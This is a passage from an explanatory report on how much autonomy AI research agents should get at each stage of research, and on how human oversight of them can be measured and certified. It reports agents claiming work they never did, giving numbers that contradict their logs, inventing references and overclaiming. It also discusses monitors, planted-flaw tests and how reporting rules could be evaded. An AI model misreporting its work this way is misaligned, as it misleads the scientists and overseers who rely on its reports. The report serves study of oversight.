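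A mistaken verdict also affects later experiments. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents trying to train a small language model faster. The agents built later experiments on 91% of the results they interpreted as improvements, though only 16% of those results beat the best so far. In a set of chip-design tasks, agents built on 52% of such results, and 29% were real improvements. If the sycophancy agents choose the wrong mixture after their first ten runs, they may spend the other 30 refining it.

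Even a real improvement may apply only to the data that the agents used. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents followed the rules in 446 runs. On new data from the year they had tuned on, these runs improved on the starting program by an average of 0.0280. On data from another year, the average gain was 0.0092, about a third as large, and 33 of the runs did worse than the starting program. The sycophancy group should therefore hold back questions on different topics until the agents have chosen a final mixture.

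Agents do not always report results selectively. In both case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents began with marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative results. The researchers reviewed the code and the model's raw outputs and found no significant attempts to game the evaluation. Seven of 11 people surveyed had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or search for statistical significance. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents behave this well, so a research group still needs a complete record of its runs.

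### Accuracy by type of claim

Agents seem to be better at calculating results than at interpreting them. The best evidence comes from an evaluation of Kosmos, a system that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours before writing reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to confirm each one through their own analysis or literature search. The scientists did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

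| Type of statement | Statements supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, or interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretation statements, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. Accumulated errors may also explain some of the difference. If an interpretation depends on three independent findings, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, all three will be right only 63% of the time.

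An interpretation can also fail when the calculations are correct. In a study of cooled mouse brains, Kosmos reproduced the chemical changes that the original researchers had found. It then tried to rule out one explanation for the changes, that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch. But the data contained only the amounts of the chemicals, and testing that explanation would have required measuring how fast they were being made.

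Agents can therefore carry out an agreed analysis at level 7, but the verdict belongs at level 4 or lower. At level 3, the sycophancy agents would present several possible explanations for a lower score: the training worked, the answers became shorter, or the model now contradicts everyone. The scientist would examine the evidence for each and choose. The decision to leave out six failed runs could be at level 5, provided the agents' request for approval shows the result with and without them.

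### References, numbers and claims in the write-up

Drafting is reversible until publication, so agents can write and rewrite a paper at level 7. The scientist's control over what the paper claims depends on how easy it is to trace each statement to its source.

References are the simplest statements to check, but they still cause problems. For the Agents4Science conference, Bianchi and colleagues built a program that searched the web for every reference in the 253 complete submissions. It flagged at least one reference in 142 papers and none in the other 111 (44%). A flagged reference may be real but hard to find, and even a real reference may not support the sentence that cites it. Most of the references could still be real, since a 2.7% chance of a flag on each reference would produce these figures if every paper had 30 references.

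The human co-authors reported similar problems. Some said many references were invented or only loosely relevant and took a lot of human work to correct. Others said the models overclaimed, describing findings as significant when the evidence was weak. A program can't detect overclaiming by searching the web, because detecting it requires judging how much the evidence supports.

Numbers can also look well supported when they are not. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-up papers on 15 open problems. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, set the research directions and standards. None of the 135 papers met all the standards, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its logs. GPT-6-Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the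 check, but it was also the judge.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a different model as judge, and twice as many passed. The failure rate is therefore uncertain, although both judges ranked the agents' developers in the same order. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to another run, measurement or experiment. For example, the sycophancy paper might report a score from training on short answers as the result of training on polite disagreement.

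A program that only searches the files for the number would accept 87% to 95% of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one that also checks whether the surrounding words identify the right result. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable to the right source. But it certified fewer than a quarter of the numbers it checked, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a missing certificate is a reason to look more closely, not a sign of fraud. The sycophancy group could prevent many of these errors by having software copy each number into the paper directly from the run record.

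### Reviewing only the finished paper

A finished paper leaves out much of what a reviewer needs to detect flaws. Luo and colleagues tested an AI reviewer that performed close to chance when it had only the paper. When it also had the logs and code, it got better at detecting each of four kinds of flaw, and it improved most on data leakage.

| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
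|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing experiments by their test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Even with the logs and code, the reviewer caught 78% of the flawed papers and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 20 out of 100 papers had a particular flaw, it would flag about 40, and a person would have to read them all to find the 16 that were really flawed. The researchers planted some of the flaws themselves, and the reviewer was a 2025 model, so a human expert might do better or worse.

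Human reviewers need the code as well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a manuscript on predicting interactions between proteins. An AI reviewer suspected a data leak that the text didn't disclose. An expert checked the code and found that the program added its predictions for connections in the test set to its training data. The expert also found a second bug that the AI reviewer had missed. Nihar Shah, one of Luo's co-authors, proposes in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* that journals and conferences audit the logs and code of AI-generated research.

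Better records also let agents limit their own claims. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system that links each claim to code and experimental results. In one project, it had comparable results for a complete method but not for every component, so it reported that the whole method worked but not how much each component contributed. A scientist can review a claim linked to its evidence much faster than one without that link.

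### Overseeing many papers at once

FARS, an automated research system, produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. That is roughly one every two and a half hours, too fast for anyone to review them all carefully. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a set of charts that help a person decide which papers to read, and demonstrates them on the first 103 FARS papers.

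AIMC maps the papers by topic, shows which weaknesses AI reviewers mention most often, and tracks how both change over time. It also plots each paper's review score against its novelty, estimated from how rare its keywords are. About 76% of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the scores alone did little to separate them. The charts of weaknesses were more informative, showing that low-scoring papers were especially likely to have weak comparisons or too little statistical testing.

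A supervising scientist who sees patterns like these can intervene once instead of 103 times. If weak baselines keep appearing, the scientist can change the instructions before the agents write the next paper. Someone reading one paper at a time might take weeks to notice.

AIMC doesn't check whether any claim is true, and Pal and Mueller have not yet tested it with expert users. Its scores and lists of weaknesses come from AI reviews, which can contain errors. A persuasive paper with a misattributed number could appear among the most promising. The scientist should therefore also audit a random sample of papers and their logs, and read in full any paper the group intends to publish.

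### Levels for the three stages

Applying the four-part test to this evidence gives the following ranges. Like the ranges for hypothesis and design, they are untested judgements.

| Decision | What the scientist needs for control | Reasonable levels |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting or repairing a cheap run | Complete logs, good tests and a spending limit | 7 |
| Starting a costly run or a physical experiment | The plan and earlier results, with time to read them before the start | 2 to 5 |
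| Deleting data | A protected copy; otherwise, a request beforehand | 7 with a copy, 5 or lower without |
| Calculating an agreed statistic | The approved code and a record of every run | 7 |
| Excluding runs or changing the analysis | The result with and without the change | 3 to 5 |
| Deciding what the results mean | Raw results, rival explanations and a test on fresh data | 2 to 4 |
| Drafting text and figures | Links from each number and reference to its source | 7 |
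| Choosing the claims | The draft, the logs and enough expertise to judge the evidence | 2 to 4 |
| Publishing | A final version that the agents can no longer change | 1 to 5 |

### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics is best suited to high levels of automation because it has proof checkers such as Lean, which Ding and colleagues rank highest among verifiers. An agent can try thousands of bad arguments without misleading anyone, as long as it reports only proofs that Lean accepts.

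In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used this kind of verification for a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

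The search for such a proof fits level 7. Even level 8 is reasonable for failed attempts, since nobody needs a report on each one and they use only computing time, which a budget can limit. The mathematicians need the formal statement and the certificate, which they can study for as long as they like before announcing anything.

They have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all +1 or −1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. An input's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that input flips. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies a fair amount, at least one input has a large influence. The guaranteed influence may depend on the degree and the variance, but not on the number of inputs.

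If an agent wrote the formal statement so that the guarantee could also shrink as the number of inputs grew, the theorem would be easy to prove. The influences always add up to at least the variance, so with *n* inputs, at least one must have an influence of at least the variance divided by *n*. Lean would correctly certify the proof, but the result would be irrelevant to the open problem. Someone who knows why the number of inputs matters could spot the mistake by reading a few lines of definitions, without following the proof.

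For this reason, the formal statement belongs at level 5 or lower even when the proof search runs at level 7 or 8. A human also needs to read the accompanying paper, because Lean does not check what the text says about the theorem's importance or its consequences for quantum computers. The sycophancy group's metric, like a formal statement, may not capture what people meant. The group is also in a weaker position, because even with a perfect metric, its 40 training runs provide only statistical evidence.

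## Do levels mislead, and how can they be set and checked?

Choosing a level for each research decision makes sense only if levels describe well who controls what, and many human-factors researchers doubt that they do. Some of their objections apply only to giving a whole system a single rating, but others also apply to a grid with a level in every cell.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, told the department to stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, advised designers to spell out which mental tasks and responsibilities belong to people and which to computers. Designers should do this for each phase of a mission and for everyone involved, from the vehicle's operator to the commander, and explain the trade-offs of each arrangement. The board thought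 how well people and machines performed together was what mattered, and that levels focused attention on the machine instead.

This is a good objection to calling the whole sycophancy project "level 7", because a laboratory director couldn't learn from that label who chose the metric. It mostly doesn't apply to the nested mapping, where each of the 20 cells names a decision. But the mapping includes only one human role, "the scientist". A real project may also have a director who sets the budget and an engineer who maintains the monitoring software, so each cell should name the person who decides. The mapping also leaves out gains and losses. For example, a binding plan makes the 40 runs easier to compare but slows the response to a surprising result.

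### Interdependence

The board's report prompted a broader attack by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*. One myth they reject is that autonomy has a single dimension. They separate self-sufficiency, or managing without help, from self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. These correspond closely to capability and permission. Another myth is that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. If the sycophancy agents take over scoring, the scientist has two new jobs, checking the scoring program and explaining to the agents what counts as giving in to a user.

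In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues mainly criticize supervisory control, adaptive automation and similar approaches for using levels to decide who does what. In teamwork, people and machines often need each other for the same task. When scoring polite refusals, for example, the agents can score thousands of clear answers but are unreliable on ambiguous ones, while the scientist can judge the ambiguous answers but has no time for the rest. Assigning scoring a level of 7 would leave out this dependence.

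The alternative that Johnson and colleagues developed is called interdependence analysis. A designer first breaks the work into small tasks and lists the abilities each one requires. For each task, the designer asks whether each party could do it reliably alone, unreliably alone, only with help, or not at all. The next step is to ask whether another party's help would be necessary, or would at least make the work faster or more reliable. Wherever help is worthwhile, the designer works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. For scoring polite refusals, the answers might look like this:

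| Requirement | What the scientist needs | What the agents need |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The ambiguous answers and the agents' provisional scores | The scientist's labels and the reasons for them |
| Predict | Which kinds of answer the agents will refer, and roughly how many | When the scientist will be available to label them |
| Direct | A way to change the scoring rule and have every answer rescored | A way to ask for labels on the answers that affect the result most |

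This objection also applies to the nested mapping, because the mapping records who may decide but not what the two sides need from each other. For example, a group could follow the grid and still give the scientist a folder of unsorted transcripts.

Interdependence analysis takes a lot of work, though. Three requirements for two parties in 20 cells would mean 120 entries, and more if a cell contains several tasks. The results are also hard to compare between projects. A journal or regulator that wants to know whether a person approved the main conclusion can find out much faster from a level. The institute where Johnson and Bradshaw worked used the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge and came second in the 2015 finals. This is some evidence that the method works in practice, but good engineers and good hardware could also explain the result. The sensible compromise is probably to give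 every decision a level and do the full analysis only for tasks that are shared.

### High automation with high human control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that more automation does not have to mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions, each of which can be low or high.

| | Low automation | High automation |
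|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | A piano or a bicycle, where the person's skill matters most | A digital camera, which sets focus and exposure while the photographer composes the picture |
| **Low human control** | A clock or a music box | An airbag, which must act faster than a person can |

Shneiderman considers high automation with high human control the right goal for most complex systems. A camera's user, for example, sees a preview, can override the settings, and can delete a bad photograph. In a sycophancy project designed this way, the agents would carry out all the training, while the scientist could watch the scores, pause any run with one click, and change the data mixture at any time.

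Levels can describe the camera because using it involves several decisions, each with its own level. The camera sets the exposure at a high level of automation, while the photographer chooses what to photograph at level 1. For any single decision at a given moment, giving the machine more authority still leaves the person with less. The part of the objection about who decides therefore does not apply to the nested mapping.

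Two projects with identical grids can give their scientists very different amounts of control. Both may be at level 7 for launching runs, but one scientist may have a preview and an undo button while the other has neither. The four-part test of meaningful human control (information, understanding, time and the power to change the outcome) is meant to detect this difference. Shneiderman's scheme describes the difference well but gives no units for either dimension, so two evaluators could easily place the same project in different corners. Good controls also don't add time for review, so a scientist with an excellent dashboard still can't review 240 decisions.

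### The 2018 exchange

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to these disputes. It opened with a paper by David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the experiment with coloured boxes. Kaber argued that frameworks of levels describe who does what but rest on untested assumptions about how people will perform. He wanted models that could predict performance from data.

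EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* mentions three criticisms from Kaber's paper. The first is that designers should not use some of the levels. Level 10 would be a terrible choice for publishing the sycophancy paper, but the scale must still include it to describe a system that works that way. The second is that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. This applies fully to the nested mapping. If the agents choose the wrong analysis at level 7, the number doesn't show whether the scientist, the engineer or the company that made the model is responsible. The third is that levels address the wrong design question. A grid can record that the scientist approves the plan, but designers still have to work out what the scientist must see to approve it well.

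Several researchers responded to Kaber. Sheridan maintained that the original scale described possibilities and was never a set of instructions. Wickens defended levels as a simple framework that had let researchers compare experiments and find the trade-off between routine performance and failures. Christopher Miller, who studies how people delegate to machines, warned that even a good scheme loses information when it divides a continuous range into a few steps. The nested mapping reduces that loss but cannot eliminate it. For example, a ten-minute veto and a one-day veto both count as level 6.

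Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels help designers of complex systems. They welcomed Kaber's interest in teamwork and trust, but pointed out in their reply that the performance data he wanted had been missing for decades. Fitts and colleagues called for such data in 1951, and in 1985 Price still found that methods for dividing work between people and machines assumed data that did not exist. The data would also have to match the specific conditions of each new design.

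Some of this data exists for AI research. *TASTE*, for example, compares models with researchers at choosing between proposals. But its results apply to particular models, which companies replace within months. A nuclear plant may keep the same control system for decades, so a slow study of that system can still be useful when the study ends. A research group would need a quick, inexpensive test that it can repeat for each new model.

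### Levels that change during a project

So far, the sycophancy group has fixed its levels before the first run, but adaptive automation changes them as the work proceeds. *Human automation interaction research* (2013) describes it as assigning tasks to people and machines in real time, to manage workload and get the best performance. The trigger might be an emergency, a drop in the operator's performance, or a bodily sign of high workload such as a change in heart rate. If an air traffic controller becomes overloaded, the computer might take over routine handovers and return them later.

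Applied carelessly to research, this could remove human control when it is already weakest. Suppose the scientist falls behind on approvals, and the software responds by moving all the waiting requests from level 5 to level 7. That clears the queue by removing the review. Unlike aircraft in flight, training runs can usually wait until the next morning, so when the scientist is overloaded, it is safer to run fewer agents than to give the same agents more permission. Letting agents restart runs that use little compute is a reasonable exception.

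Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed an alternative, delegation, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). The person decides how much to hand over each time, as a manager does with staff. They based the approach on a sports team's playbook, where a short call sets off a plan that everyone knows. The person can name only the goal, choose a ready-made plan (a "play"), or specify individual steps and limits, and the machine fills in the rest.

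The scientist could define a play called "screen ten mixtures", in which the agents train each mixture once, drop the worst five, and train the others again, for a total of 15 runs. On a quiet day, the scientist might let the agents choose the mixtures. Before a deadline, the scientist might name all ten and forbid any change to the test questions. The level of automation can change with each instruction, but only the scientist changes it.

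Miller and Parasuraman described a trade-off in delegation between the person's workload and the machine's unpredictability, since detailed instructions take effort and brief ones leave more room for surprises. A person can also delegate too much because they are tired or overconfident. The group can prevent the worst mistakes by setting a maximum level of automation for each decision in advance, so that no play can include, for example, publishing without approval.

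### Raising and lowering a level

A group that wants to raise a level needs to know how often the agents would make a bad decision without review. Suppose the scientist has approved 60 small runs at level 5 and found nothing to correct. Agents that make a mistake in almost 5% of launches would still have about a one in 20 chance of producing the same record.

The record is even weaker if the scientist misses mistakes. If the scientist catches only 60% of planted errors, the same 60 clean approvals are compatible with an error rate as high as about 8%. To lower that limit to 1%, the group would need about 500 clean approvals from the same scientist, or 300 from a perfect reviewer. The calculation assumes that the agents don't change, that mistakes are independent, and that future launches are no harder than past ones.

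The right limit on the error rate depends on how serious a mistake would be. An error rate of 8% is tolerable for a $20 run but not for the $2,000 one. For an irreversible decision such as publishing, a small project could not realistically collect enough clean approvals to show that the error rate is low enough.

Decisions without a clear right answer need a different test. The scientist could again choose a hypothesis before seeing the agents' recommendation. If the choices differ, the group could test both hypotheses, provided it has the resources. Agreement alone would be weak evidence that the choice is right, because the agents and the scientist may share a mistaken assumption.

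Lowering a level should need much less evidence, since an unnecessary approval usually costs only some delay. Any of these events would be a good reason:

- The developer replaces the model, or the group gives the agents a new tool.
- An agent gets around a limit or makes a false report.
- Someone finds a flaw in the metric or another verifier.
- The supervisor leaves, or starts to miss planted errors.

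When something fails, the level of automation should fall for every decision that relied on it. If the sycophancy metric turns out to reward models that contradict everyone, the agents should stop choosing mixtures by that score, even if they made no mistakes. The scientist must also recheck the earlier choices, because lowering the level affects only future decisions.

### Certificates and risk tiers

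A group that sets its own levels also has an incentive to set them generously. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. To get one, a developer would submit an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent belongs at that level. A substantial change to the agent or its environment would require a new assessment.

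The sycophancy agents might get a certificate for level 4 on the Feng scale, where the user is an approver, as long as they work on isolated machines. If the group then gave them an email account, the certificate would no longer apply.

Certificates would help someone deciding whether to let an unfamiliar agent into a project. But a single maximum level for the whole agent brings back the problem of averaging five stages into one number. An agent may warrant much more freedom to repair code than to interpret results, so a useful certificate would list a maximum for each kind of decision. Certifying the agent also can't guarantee that the approver is competent. And if assessing each new model takes months, the model may be out of date by the time it is certified.

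Liu, Saxena and Asthana's (2026) *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the Feng levels to decide how strict a company's controls should be. An assessor scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 12 dimensions, including human supervision, reversibility, access to other systems and the sensitivity of data. A single score of 3 or a Feng level of 5 puts the agent in the high-risk tier. A team of agents inherits the highest tier of any member, and users must reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or setting change.

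With this rule, a good average can't cancel out a serious danger. In fact the average never changes the risk tier, although Liu and colleagues use it to distinguish medium from low risk. Low risk requires a score of 1 on every dimension, and any average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out low risk.

The rule also produces tiers that are too coarse for setting the level of each decision, though they may be acceptable for deciding which projects deserve a closer look. The framework gives a score of 3 to "continuous autonomous feedback loops", so if the sycophancy agents use each round of results to choose the next without approval, their project is high-risk, in the same tier as an agent that can move a bank's money.

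### Proposals for reporting levels

When companies use agents to build more capable AI, the levels matter to outsiders too. The British government's AI Security Institute explains in its *Technical primer* (2026) that as AI systems do more of this work, each generation has more influence on the next. It also warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and test safeguards.

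Several organisations therefore want levels to inform oversight. Pistillo and colleagues at the evaluation company Apollo Research report that a 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues treats autonomy level as one factor in how much oversight a research agent needs. Pistillo's team would combine the level with the agent's resources, such as the computing power it can use at its own discretion and its access to training runs and safety tests. This addition is useful because an agent that chooses its own experiments on one processor can do much less damage than an agent at the same level with a whole data centre.

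In a November 2026 report to the governor, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, California's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring companies to report automation levels, much as Anthropic has done voluntarily. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists related proposals, including independent testing throughout training and deployment, power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". None of these recommendations is law yet. The definition needs work, because even careless approval counts as human input, so a company could avoid the cap by having someone approve whatever the agents propose.

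At the federal level, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Companies have reason to be wary of such rules because detailed reports could reveal their research plans to competitors, so Pistillo and colleagues would allow confidential reports to government. Citing OpenAI, they also caution that it is unclear how common measures, such as the share of code that AI writes, relate to research progress. Voluntary access also has limits. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

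### Apollo's measures

The measures that Pistillo and colleagues propose cover reviewing agents' work, setting research directions and authorising major steps.

| What to measure | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Whether review catches problems | The share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss |
| How quickly people respond | The time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix |
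| Who sets research directions | A level for each kind of task, a flag for any line of research in which AI leads every task, and the resources agents can use without approval |
| Who authorises major steps | A list of decisions reserved for people, the share of planted bad proposals that people reject, and every case in which an agent made a reserved decision |

Other industries already use planted flaws. American airport security officers see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester already knows. Apollo has run similar tests on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might profit from a requirement for outside testing. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

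The first measure might not show how well those reviewers do. Suppose AI monitors catch 90 of 100 planted flaws, and the reviewers look only at what the monitors flag. The overall miss rate is 10% no matter how well the reviewers do. To measure their performance, a company would have to send some planted flaws directly to them and report the results separately.

The flag for AI-led research is needed because the total share of tasks that AI leads can hide a project that AI runs from start to finish. Even a breakdown by kind of task may not reveal such a project. Suppose two companies each have four lines of research, and each line has five tasks, one for each stage. At both companies, AI leads five of the 20 tasks.

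| Task | Company A: where AI leads | Company B: where AI leads |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Line 1 | Line 1 |
| Design | Line 2 | Line 1 |
| Execution | Line 3 | Line 1 |
| Analysis | Line 4 | Line 1 |
| Write-up | Line 1 | Line 1 |

Both companies would report that AI leads 25% of tasks overall and 25% of each kind. But people lead at least three tasks in every line at company A, while AI leads all of line 1 at company B, and its results could feed into the next model. Because the published percentages are the same, only the flag shows this difference.

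The flag is a reason to examine line 1, but it does not prove that nobody is in control, because a person may still approve the outputs when AI leads every task. Company B could also easily avoid the flag by having a person lead the write-up, even though AI still chose the question, ran the experiments and interpreted the results.

Planted flawed proposals are harder to evade, because they test whether a person's approval makes any difference. If the person who authorises large training runs rejects only two of 20 flawed proposals, the company can hardly claim that a human makes the decision. But such decisions may be rare, and a company that starts ten large runs a year would have to plant twice as many flawed proposals as real ones. The approver would soon learn to expect them. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the measured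 rejection rate would probably be too high.
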